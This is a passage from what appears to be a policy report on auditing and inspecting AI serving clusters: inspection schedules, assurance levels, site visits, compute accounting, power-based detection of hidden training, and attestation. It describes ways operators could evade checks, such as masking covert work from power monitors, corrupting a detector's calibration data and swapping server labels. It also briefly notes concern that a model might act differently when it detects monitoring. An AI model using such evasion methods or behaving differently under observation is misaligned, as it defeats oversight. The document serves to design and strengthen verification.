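| 3 years | 100% | 548 days | 2,800 |
| 1 year | 100% | 183 days | 940 |
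| 1 year | 50% | 548 days | 2,800 |
| 35 days | 100% | 17.5 days | 90 |
| 35 days | 50% | 52.5 days | 270 |
| 1 day | 10% | 9.5 days | 50 |

An annual inspection that misses half of all mismatches is no better than a perfect inspection every three years, but a daily check that catches one in ten mismatches is better than a perfect check every 35 days.

These results assume that a mismatch lasts, that it begins independently of the inspection dates, and that each inspection has an independent chance of finding it. None of these assumptions is reliable. The fault behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 lasted 16 hours, so a check every 35 days would have had about a 2 percent chance of coinciding with it. Inspectors can find such a brief fault afterwards only if they have a record of past settings. An operator who knows the inspection date can hide a mismatch for the day. If inspectors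 don't examine DNS settings this year, they probably won't next year either, so a second inspection is unlikely to find a mismatch in those settings.

Mismatches that every run of a check misses can account for most of the average detection time. Suppose an automatic daily check always catches 90 percent of mismatches but can never detect the rest, and an annual inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding each one that the check misses. The mean time to detection is then about 55 days, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent that the daily check misses. Running that check every hour would reduce the mean by less than half a day, while inspecting every six months would reduce it to about 28 days.

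An operator can also choose the interval based on how much harm it is willing to risk. If it accepts an average of 100 extra harmful answers from any single fault, a perfect check every 39 days is enough for the thirteen servers. But if the filter stopped working on the whole cluster, the cluster would produce about 495 extra harmful answers a day, and the check would have to run roughly every ten hours. One interval for the whole cluster would therefore be too long for some faults or needlessly short for others.

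A regulator with a fixed budget also has to choose between longer inspections and more frequent ones. If inspectors found half of all mismatches in a one-week visit and 60 percent in a two-week visit, a mismatch would go unnoticed for an average of 274 days with two separate one-week visits a year, compared with 426 days with one two-week visit. If they found every mismatch in two weeks, the single visit would be better, at 183 days. Inspectors could measure how much the extra time helps by planting harmless mismatches and recording how many they find with each added day of work.

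### Three speeds of inspection

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors assess the faster-changing parts of an AI company more often. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, release procedures and general security once or twice a year. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the company's controls had worked. Automatic monitoring would cover configuration, the model's behaviour and patterns of use, and raise an alert when the system departed from its certified settings. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should consider how much each part affects risk and how confident they need to be.

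The proposal responds to several ways an accurate audit can mislead. Auditors may examine a test copy of a system and assume that the public version has the same settings. Routing rules may differ by user group or time of day, so a morning audit of the example cluster could miss a rule that bypasses the filter at the evening peak. A company may also run dozens of other versions for particular customers or its own staff, some with weaker safeguards than the one the auditors saw.

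Event-triggered inspections happen when the risk of a mismatch is highest, but only if someone recognises the event. The release of a new model is obvious, but thirteen servers missing an update may go unnoticed. A company can also avoid a trigger by dividing a large change into small ones. Inspections at fixed intervals don't depend on the operator declaring anything, and they let a regulator plan its staffing, but they may come months after a change that needed immediate attention.

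A regulator therefore needs both a fixed schedule and event triggers. UK major-hazard rules combine the five-year limit with duties to review the safety report after a major accident, when new knowledge justifies it, and before significant modifications. For the example cluster, the triggers could include a change that fails the screening test, an exception that passes its expiry date, a serious incident, or the discovery of a new way to evade filters.

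Brundage and colleagues propose lapsing certification, in which each certificate would specify the model version, the safety configuration, the route by which users reach the system, and the kinds of change that require a new assessment. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. They point to information security, where certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously, and to aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the terms of its approval must seek an amendment. They concede that the AI field has not agreed which changes should trigger recertification.

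A certificate should stay valid through changes that the approved procedure allows. If every change cancelled it, the example cluster would lose its certificate every week and customers would start to ignore the cancellations. The certificate should become provisional when the operator can't show that a condition still holds, and lapse when a check shows that the condition has failed. A heavy penalty for a lapse would discourage the operator from looking for mismatches, so a mismatch that the operator finds and reports promptly should carry a lighter penalty than one that an inspector finds. This system still depends on frequent checks, because nobody can act on a lapsed assumption until they know it has lapsed.

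### Four levels of assurance

How deeply auditors look determines p in the formula. The table below summarises the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Access | Method | Estimated cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, with and without its filters; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
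| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; safety cases, log samples, records of computing use and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; trying to defeat its safeguards; checking that the examined system is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
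| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous access to safety-related internal messages | Continuous automatic monitoring; compute accounting; review of major decisions as staff make them | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including data centres at short notice | Hardware attestation; destructive tests on sample chips; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

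An AAL-1 audit can't establish whether the example cluster matches its safety case, because the auditors largely take the company's word for what is running. AAL-2 is the lowest useful level for this purpose. Its auditors compare statistical patterns in the answers of the examined and deployed models, and verify most or all of the safety case. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

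The cost looks manageable for a company of that size. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, running the example cluster for a year would cost about $175 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1 percent. A shortage of skilled auditors may limit inspections more than money does.

In January, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

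Progress since then has been uneven. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which relied on API access and written answers from OpenAI, resembled AAL-1. METR's work inside Anthropic since October has some features of AAL-2 and AAL-3, including broad access to internal systems and no fixed end date. OpenAI's pilots are shorter and exclude public serving clusters. AAL-2 requires an assessor to confirm that the model under examination is the one serving the public, but no public account of these arrangements appears to describe an assessor doing this.

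No AAL-2 audit has been completed, which suggests that companies and auditors have been slower to carry them out than a reader of the January forecast might expect. This doesn't refute the forecast, which concerned when such audits would become feasible. The early-2027 date for AAL-3 looks optimistic, because that level requires full access to every model and even METR may not see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture have promised the kind of investment the forecast depended on, but spread over five years.

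### Announced and unannounced visits

The NRC tells a plant which areas an engineering inspection will cover at least 90 days before inspectors arrive. This gives the plant time to gather documents and make sure the right engineers are available. It may also prompt staff to find and correct honest mistakes before the inspection. That makes the plant safer, but it also makes the inspectors' results a poor guide to how the plant normally runs. With 90 days' notice, the operator of the example cluster could update the thirteen servers, and the inspectors would never learn that its update procedure had failed.

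Advance notice can reduce the chance of detecting deliberate deception almost to zero. An operator who turns off the filter at busy hours could leave it on for the two weeks of the visit. Unannounced visits also reveal habits that staff don't think of as violations, like Millstone's routine of unloading a full core, because they have no time to rehearse the official procedure.

The EU's medical device regulation, as adopted in 2017, combines the two by requiring certification bodies to audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, but some kinds would be practical much sooner. An inspector could arrive at the example cluster's building without warning even if the hardware needed for the rest of AAL-4 didn't exist.

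Inspectors should give less notice than an operator would need to hide a mismatch. Replacing hundreds of servers takes days, so inspectors could give a few hours' notice and still find the wrong hardware. An engineer can restore a filter setting in under a minute, so even an unannounced visit could miss the change. To catch changes in software, inspectors need either remote access that lets them read settings whenever they choose or a continuous record that the operator can't alter.

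Making the timing unpredictable can delay detection. If visits were completely random and averaged one a year, a lasting mismatch would go unnoticed for 365 days on average, even if every visit caught any mismatch present. That is twice as long as with fixed annual dates, because some gaps between visits would be very long. Choosing one random day in each calendar year reduces the average delay to about 213 days. But after a February visit, the operator would know that no other was due until January, so inspectors should keep a small chance of returning in the same year.

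Surprise visits also cause disruption, and the relevant experts may be away. Inspectors should therefore schedule interviews about governance and the safety case, and reserve surprise visits for checking equipment, settings and the night shift. The law or agreement that authorises the visits should set a maximum time between arrival and access to the first server. Otherwise the operator's security staff could delay the inspectors indefinitely.

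### Obstacles to continuous monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why continuous monitoring is difficult. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report documents the problems practitioners describe but doesn't measure how often each occurs, and some of their complaints may be out of date.

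Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Some asked whether anyone had established baselines for judging performance, and called for thresholds that would trigger a response. Rao and colleagues also list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. An approved baseline would solve part of this problem for the example cluster, because software can compare a file's fingerprint or a filter's setting with a known correct value.

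Behaviour is harder to monitor because correct answers are often missing. Rao and colleagues found that reliable labels for live data may arrive late, cost too much or not exist. If the example cluster's staff read 10,000 randomly chosen requests, they would expect to find 0.1 dangerous ones, far too few to measure how well the filter works. They would need to send test prompts with known correct answers through the live system, and keep changing the prompts so that the filter's developers couldn't prepare for them.

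Logs can also be hard to combine when the parts of a large system keep them separately. A poorly designed monitoring program may count an offline server as a match instead of a mismatch.

Monitoring can also produce more alerts than people can handle. Comparing all 1,250 servers every five minutes means 360,000 comparisons a day. Even if only one in 10,000 raised a false alarm, staff would face 36 a day. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly. The operator should decide how to respond before switching the monitor on, and should group alerts with the same cause so that one faulty update doesn't generate 1,250 separate alerts.

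Participants were also concerned about cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and the privacy of users whose conversations appear in logs. These problems affect configuration checks less than behavioural checks, because a program can compare settings without reading what anyone typed. Rao and colleagues also report concerns that a model might behave differently when it detects monitoring. That could distort behavioural tests, but it wouldn't change a file's fingerprint unless the model could tamper with the files or the checking program. The difficulty of monitoring behaviour is therefore a weak reason to delay configuration checks.

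### A schedule for the example cluster

The proposed schedule in the table below is based on these calculations. Only the 35-day interval comes directly from a rule in force elsewhere, and no AI regulator or company has adopted the schedule as a whole.

| Check | When | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, system prompt and routing settings on every server | Every five minutes | A program that the serving engineers can't edit, with a copy of each alert sent to the inspector |
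| Number of requests received against number filtered | Daily | The operator, using write-once records |
| Full baseline, including network links, DNS, built-in software and access lists | Every 35 days | The operator, with the results sent to the inspector |
| Settings and marked test requests on servers that the inspector chooses | Random days, about once a month | The inspector, remotely |
| Filter performance against current attack methods | Every three months, and when a new method appears | A tester independent of the filter's developers |
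| Building, equipment and working habits | One unannounced day a year, with a small chance of a second | Inspectors on site |
| Governance and the safety case itself | Yearly, and after any material change or serious incident | Auditors and the original reviewers, by appointment |

After a year of monthly checks that find no mismatches, the operator will probably ask for longer intervals. A clean year is weak evidence that mismatches are rare. Even if each check caught every mismatch since the previous check, a cluster that averaged three random mismatches a year would have about a 5 percent chance of a clean year. If each check caught only half of them, a cluster that averaged six would have the same chance. Before it agrees to less frequent checks, the regulator should plant mismatches to measure how many the checks catch.

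## Inspecting the building, the chips and the network

Inspectors on site can check machines, cables and working habits that a remote check of settings would miss. No regulator appears to visit frontier AI clusters to compare them with their safety cases. Two existing kinds of inspection offer models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks that exported chips stay where their licences allow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

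### A site visit, step by step

The table below proposes an order for a visit to the example cluster.

| Step | Evidence the inspectors take | Typical discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Dated copies of the approved baseline, as-built record, rack map and exceptions | The rack map shows 1,250 servers, but the inventory lists 1,246 |
| Walkdown | A floor plan marked up on site; photographs with times | A rack that appears on no drawing |
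| Serial numbers | Numbers read from the labels and from the running chips | A technician replaced a chip but didn't update the inventory |
| Network connections | A list of where every outgoing cable ends; settings copied from the network switches | A maintenance link that the record lists as removed still works |
| Power and cooling | Meter readings with times | The cluster draws more power than the listed servers can explain |
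| Logs | Copies made in the inspectors' presence, with their fingerprints | Six hours are missing from the filter's log |
| Staff interviews | Notes that each employee has read and corrected | Staff describe a shortcut that no procedure mentions |
| Closing meeting | A list of discrepancies, each with an owner and a date | The operator explains a discrepancy with a document that inspectors haven't seen |

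**Preparation.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an inspection that begins with documents. The company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. A request for these documents would give away a surprise visit, so the operator of the example cluster should file them routinely with its 35-day check. The inspectors choose which servers to check before they arrive but name each one only when they reach its rack.

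Inspectors should walk the whole floor before checking individual machines, and look in storerooms, under raised floors and behind locked doors for equipment that isn't on the drawings.

Serial-number labels are weak evidence of a server's identity. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men set up dummy servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should check the credentials of staff and visitors, look for signs that stickers have been moved, and confirm that each sampled server works. A stronger test is to have the running chip authenticate itself with the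 secret key that the manufacturer built into it.

**Network connections.** Inspectors trace every cable leaving the cluster to its far end and look for modems or wireless equipment that could connect without a cable. They also need the switch settings, because one cable can carry several virtual networks. A cable that matches the drawing could still carry an unapproved route around the filter.

**Power and cooling.** Suppose the logs imply that the 1,250 listed servers draw 8 kilowatts each, or 10 megawatts in total. If the meter on their supply reads 10.4 megawatts, the extra 400 kilowatts could be powering 50 unlisted servers, or the estimate of the normal load could be too low. The cooling system gives a second reading, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat. In a water-cooled cluster, 239 litres of water a second, warming by 10°C, would carry away about 10 megawatts of heat.

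**Logs.** Inspectors should choose the dates themselves and collect logs from systems that different teams run. An engineer who edits the filter's log may not be able to edit the record of requests at the network's edge.

Inspectors often learn more by asking employees to demonstrate a task than by asking them to describe it. For example, an inspector might ask a technician to replace a server and watch whether the marked test request comes before or after the machine starts serving users. Inspectors should conduct some interviews without managers present.

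**Closing meeting.** The IAEA's guide to facilitating its verification activities (2014) recommends opening and closing meetings with the operator's key staff. At the closing meeting, inspectors summarise their work and any problems, and the operator can resolve simple ones on the spot. Inspectors can't announce conclusions or sign minutes. The same rule should apply to inspectors of AI clusters, since an inspector who has worked all day beside helpful staff may be too quick to accept an explanation. If a discrepancy remains, the IAEA may keep the nuclear material under seal while it evaluates the problem. Inspectors at a cluster could likewise seal a suspect server with its disks inside.

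### How many servers to check

Inspectors can't examine all 1,250 servers by hand in a day, so they take a random sample. If the cluster has N servers, m of them altered, and the inspectors check n, the probability of finding at least one altered server is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that contain only unaltered servers. The table below gives the results for the example cluster.

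| Servers checked | Chance of finding at least one of 12 altered servers | Chance of finding a single altered server |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 5% |
| 275 | 95% | 22% |
| 1,188 | Almost 100% | 95% |

At five minutes a server, a sample of 275 takes about 23 hours, which four inspectors could finish in six. If only one server has been altered, the chance of finding it is n/N, the share of the cluster that inspectors check, so they'd have to check 1,188 servers to reach 95 percent. One altered server matters if attackers know its address, so sampling is a poor defence against a deliberate bypass. The automatic settings checks cover every server, so inspectors can use the hand-checked sample to look for faults that only a person on site can find.

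The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered server they examine. If they miss one in five, the chance of finding at least one with a sample of 275 falls from 95 to about 90 percent. The formula also assumes that the inventory is complete, because inspectors can't sample a server that isn't listed, and that the operator can't repair the chosen servers before inspectors reach them.

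Inspectors can do better if they know where trouble is likely. The IAEA divides nuclear material into groups of similar items and samples each group. At the example cluster, one group could be the servers that were offline during the last filter update. If there were 40, inspectors could check them all and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the other 1,210.

### How nuclear inspectors check a design

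The IAEA's procedure for comparing a nuclear plant with its design is called design information verification. A country first completes a questionnaire about the plant. According to the *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, the answers cover:

- the plant's purpose, capacity and location
- its layout, and the form, location and flow of nuclear material
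- the features that help inspectors account for the material, contain it and watch it
- the procedures for nuclear accounting and control

When a country decides to build a nuclear plant, it sends preliminary information to the IAEA, which analyses it before inspectors visit. Early visits matter because walls and radiation later keep inspectors from seeing much of the plant. Inspectors may photograph the moulds for concrete before workers fill them. Once the plant is built, they walk through it with detailed plans, measure rooms with laser range finders, check tank capacities against the declared figures, and look for features that the plans don't show. They may also wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

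The IAEA typically repeats the verification once a year, often when it checks the plant's stock of nuclear material. It also returns when the operator modifies the plant, and the visits continue until it confirms that the plant has been decommissioned. It keeps a list of each plant's essential equipment, and the operator must report changes to that equipment in advance.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container or door, and cameras record movements. Inspectors can then rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it, which the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". The method needs upkeep, as when one operator enlarged a spent-fuel store and a crane beside a temporary wall blocked a camera's view. Inspectors compared the store's dimensions with its design to confirm that nobody had opened a new route for the fuel. The IAEA's core group of about 275 inspectors covers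 more than 1,300 sites and verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

Some plants also report changes in their stock through a secure electronic mailbox. They hold new or outgoing material for an agreed period, normally one to three working days, so that inspectors can arrive at short notice and check it against the latest report.

### What carries over to a data centre

An AI regulator could copy the declaration, the early visits and the list of essential equipment with few changes. Inspectors would photograph cables before builders cover them with the floor. The operator could report each replaced server through a mailbox and keep the old server for three days. Cameras at the loading bay would show whether equipment arrived without an entry in the inventory.

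At Meta's fault rate, technicians would open about a hundred of the example cluster's servers a month. If every server had a seal, staff would soon treat broken seals as normal. Seals would work better on unused network ports and on the cabinets that hold the external network links, because technicians rarely need access to either.

Seals and cameras can't show that the software is unchanged, because an engineer in another country can loosen the filter without entering the building or breaking a seal. Nuclear inspectors can detect stolen uranium by counting what remains, but this doesn't work for a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. For software, continuity of knowledge has to come from the five-minute settings checks and write-once logs, although seals can protect the device that runs those checks.

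### An account of chip-hours

Compute accounting borrows the idea of a material balance from nuclear inspections. Over 30 days, the example cluster's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the logs assign 6.6 million of them to approved work, including time spent waiting for requests, and repair records explain another 0.4 million as downtime:

7.2 million − 6.6 million − 0.4 million = 0.2 million unexplained chip-hours

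That is 2.8 percent of the total, equivalent to 278 chips running all month. To see how much training it would allow, assume that the chips are NVIDIA A100s, which can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and that training achieves 40 percent of that speed:

200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10^22 operations

This is between a quarter and a third of the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and about a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Chips three times as fast would triple the figure. Unexplained time on this scale wouldn't be enough to train a new frontier model in a month, but it would be more than enough to train an existing model further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

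The gap doesn't prove that anyone trained anything, and its pattern is more informative than its size. If all the missing hours belong to the same 35 servers, someone may have disconnected those servers from the logging system, by accident or on purpose. If about 40 minutes a day are missing for every chip, the logs probably omit the time between jobs. Inspectors should also test the other entries, because an operator could record hidden work as downtime. They can compare the repair records with the parts that technicians ordered, and the number of chips with the count from the walkdown.

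Work can be hidden even when the account balances. A chip that serves users rarely runs at full capacity, and a second program can use the spare capacity. The log would correctly show an hour of approved work, even though the chip was also doing something else.

### Whether power readings can find hidden work

A power meter may not expose the second program, even though every operation uses energy, because the energy per operation varies widely with the format and values of the numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide from a meter. On A100 chips, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. An operator can run its declared work with low-energy operations, let the inspectors assume that the work needed more energy, and use the difference for hidden work.

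The upper limit on hidden work is expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case it was 1.16, which is above 1 because the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. This bound is cautious, and an operator might not manage to hide that much, but one constructed schedule could hide at least 0.41. If inspectors can repeat the declared work under observed conditions and the operator is placed under further restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059. For the example cluster, even that would equal about 425,000 chip-hours at full speed, more than twice the gap in the account. A monthly energy total can therefore help find undeclared servers, but it can't show that the declared ones did only declared work.

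Moment-to-moment changes in the current reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, serving and training. Kimpson then trained a statistical model on only idling and serving, and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with serving, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

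The result is striking, but it comes from a single chip running a small model. If every chip in the example cluster had a probe with the same false alarm rate, staff would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. That estimate is rough because it rests on one false alarm, but the method would still need much more testing at scale. Kimpson looked for hidden training, so the results don't show whether a probe would detect a loosened filter. The tests also didn't include an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

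The method also depends on recordings that contain only approved work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds in all) to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but this monitor would have passed because it still caught ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip runs while they record.

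Kimpson's approach partly addresses a weakness in earlier detectors, which learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Two other studies from 2026 trained detectors this way and reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43 percent against a disguise the detector hadn't seen in training.

### Proposals for checking large clusters

Much of this research began with treaty proposals. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of its training runs. Harack and colleagues (2025) examined how countries that distrust each other could verify agreements on AI.

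Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep a log of their work
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
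- national intelligence

They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Operators could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The later results on power draw support this doubt about the technical layers, since the sensor layer was meant to estimate total computation from power meters.

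Whistleblowing and interviews would be the best layers to start with for the example cluster. An engineer who knows about a bypass can report it before anyone has built a reliable sensor, and a regulator can use ordinary employment law to protect that engineer from dismissal.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the idea of a network tap, a device at the edge of the data centre that would record a fingerprint and a time for all the traffic that enters or leaves. Later, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. With a 32-byte fingerprint for each request and each answer, the records would be small, about 3.2 gigabytes a day for the paper's example cluster. Repeating the declared work exactly is harder, since even a rounding difference could change the fingerprint.

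### Rented clusters

An AI company may rent its serving cluster from a cloud company, which owns the building and may have other customers on the same floor, so an approval that binds only the AI company gives inspectors no right to enter. The cloud company may also move work between physical servers, so a server that inspectors examine in the morning may no longer be serving the AI company's users in the afternoon.

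The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank's contract for cloud services that support critical functions to give the bank and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. An AI regulator could refuse to approve a safety case unless the operator's cloud contract gave the operator and the regulator similar rights. The contract should also reserve specific servers for the approved system, or require the cloud company to record each time it moves the system to different servers.

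Renting gives inspectors one advantage, a second set of records. The cloud company bills by use, so it has little reason to leave hours off an invoice. If it charged for 7.2 million chip-hours and the AI company reported only 6.5 million, inspectors would have a discrepancy before they visited. Avellar and Grunewald list audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as a way to enforce export rules, but class them as new and only moderately effective.

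### Sites abroad

Inspectors have no automatic right to enter a data centre in another country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that on-site inspection needs the host country's agreement, while remote methods such as satellite images are poor at finding violations in software. A regulator can still make access a condition of approval for any site that serves users in its own country, but it would also need the host government's permission. It could offer joint inspections or accept the work of a local auditor that both governments trust.

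If travel is impractical, an auditor can direct a video tour, telling the staff carrying the camera where to turn, which rack to open and what code to hold up. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute an old recording, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a false video feed in real time. They rate video tours as less effective than in-person visits.

They give a higher rating to a method that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within five milliseconds should be no more than 500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with its own key to show that another machine didn't send it. Researchers have built a basic version for NVIDIA's H100 chips, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell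 chips first. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of trusted servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An operator could mislead the system by using unusually fast private links or taking control of a trusted server. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported advanced chips, passed a US House committee in March 2026.

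BIS could also ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, perhaps to the nearest US embassy. This would show that the owner still had the chip in the right region, and a location check would show roughly where it was running. Neither check would show what software the chip ran, so the example cluster would still need checks of its filter and settings.

Inspectors must also consider sites that the company hasn't declared. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that schemes that monitor known chips have the same weakness, because they would miss work in a small secret data centre. For a commercial service, inspectors can compare the number of requests billed to customers with the number the approved cluster handles. If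 the company bills for 60 million requests a day and the cluster handles 50 million, another system is answering the remaining 10 million.

### Protecting trade secrets

A floor plan and a list of network links would help a competitor or a thief, so operators have a legitimate reason to limit what inspectors take away. Nuclear regulators face the same problem. The *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, is marked "highly confidential" and requires a signature on delivery.

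The IAEA also allows "managed access" under some agreements. An operator can choose the inspectors' route to keep them away from sensitive equipment, and its security staff can review photographs with them. The IAEA may leave sensitive photographs at the plant under its own seal for inspectors to consult on the next visit. But the restrictions must not stop inspectors from achieving the purpose of the visit.

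Inspectors at the example cluster could work in much the same way. To check the model weights, they need only compare the fingerprint of the file on a server with the approved fingerprint, and neither would help anyone rebuild the model. They could keep the marked-up floor plan in a sealed cabinet on site and take away only the list of discrepancies. If the operator refuses access to a room or a log, the inspectors should record which claim in the safety case they couldn't check, and the regulator should treat that claim as unverified.

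## Checking which model and safeguards are being served

An auditor can test one version of an AI system while users receive another, sometimes because of nothing worse than a forgotten setting.

Volkswagen created such a gap on purpose. Software in about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which laboratory tests missed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving, and in September 2015 American regulators accused the company of cheating.

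To check whether a deployed AI system matches the approved one, auditors can ask for proof of which software the servers have loaded, or they can examine the answers that users receive. Apple already provides proof of the loaded software for its own AI service. For the safeguards in a frontier model's safety case, both methods are still being researched and tested, and no regulator appears to require either.

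### From the approved file to the running server

Suppose reviewers have approved one set of weights and version 4 of the filter for the example cluster. The table below lists six steps that would link this approval to the live servers.

| Step | What happens | What it proves | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Reviewers compute the fingerprint of each approved file | A file with the same fingerprint is identical to the approved one | That the reviewers tested this file and not another |
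| Reproducible build | A second team turns the filter's source code into a program and gets an identical file | The program came from the source code that reviewers read | The build tools, and the reviewers' reading of the code |
| Signature | Two people sign the fingerprint with secret keys | The holders of those keys approved this version | That nobody has stolen or misused the keys |
| Transparency log | The operator adds the signed fingerprint to a public list that allows no deletions | The version is part of a history that the operator can't quietly rewrite | That outsiders read the log and compare copies |
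| Attestation | The chip fingerprints the software as it loads and signs the result | A genuine chip loaded this software | The chip's maker and the security of the building |
| Comparison | The auditor checks each server's statement against the approved baseline | The server loaded approved software | That the baseline and the list of servers are complete |

The tools that turn source code into a program often insert the date or a folder name, so two teams can get different files from the same code. Engineers have to remove these differences to make the build reproducible before an outsider can confirm the result. The auditor can't check the weights this way, because training a frontier model a second time would be far too expensive and would probably produce different numbers. Instead, the auditor has to rely on tests that reviewers ran on that exact weights file.

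Web browsers already use transparency logs to catch false website certificates. An AI operator could publish a filter's fingerprint in a similar log without publishing the filter, so the log needn't reveal trade secrets. The log is most useful when users' software refuses to connect to a server whose software isn't in it. The operator then can't give one customer, or the auditor, a special version without recording that version in the public log.

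For attestation, the auditor sends each server a new random number, which the chip includes in its signed statement so that the operator can't reuse an old statement. The statement covers only what the chip measured, usually at start-up. If the filter reads its sensitivity from a database later, the statement won't include it. The operator therefore has to put such settings in the measured files, or have the measured software record every later change. The statement must also include the options used to start the program, since these can make it compress the weights. Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it, and researchers have found flaws in several generations of it.

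### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple commits to publishing the software on its servers, a signed inventory of the components and a log of every version it deploys, according to ConductAtlas' *Verifiable Transparency and Public Software Inspection*. An Apple device encrypts each request for particular servers and trusts only those running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Outside researchers can examine the system in a virtual laboratory, as SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported.

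Until 2026, Apple's Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. At its developer conference that year, Apple announced that it would extend the service to other data centres (Neowin, *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding requests will run on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, using models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini.

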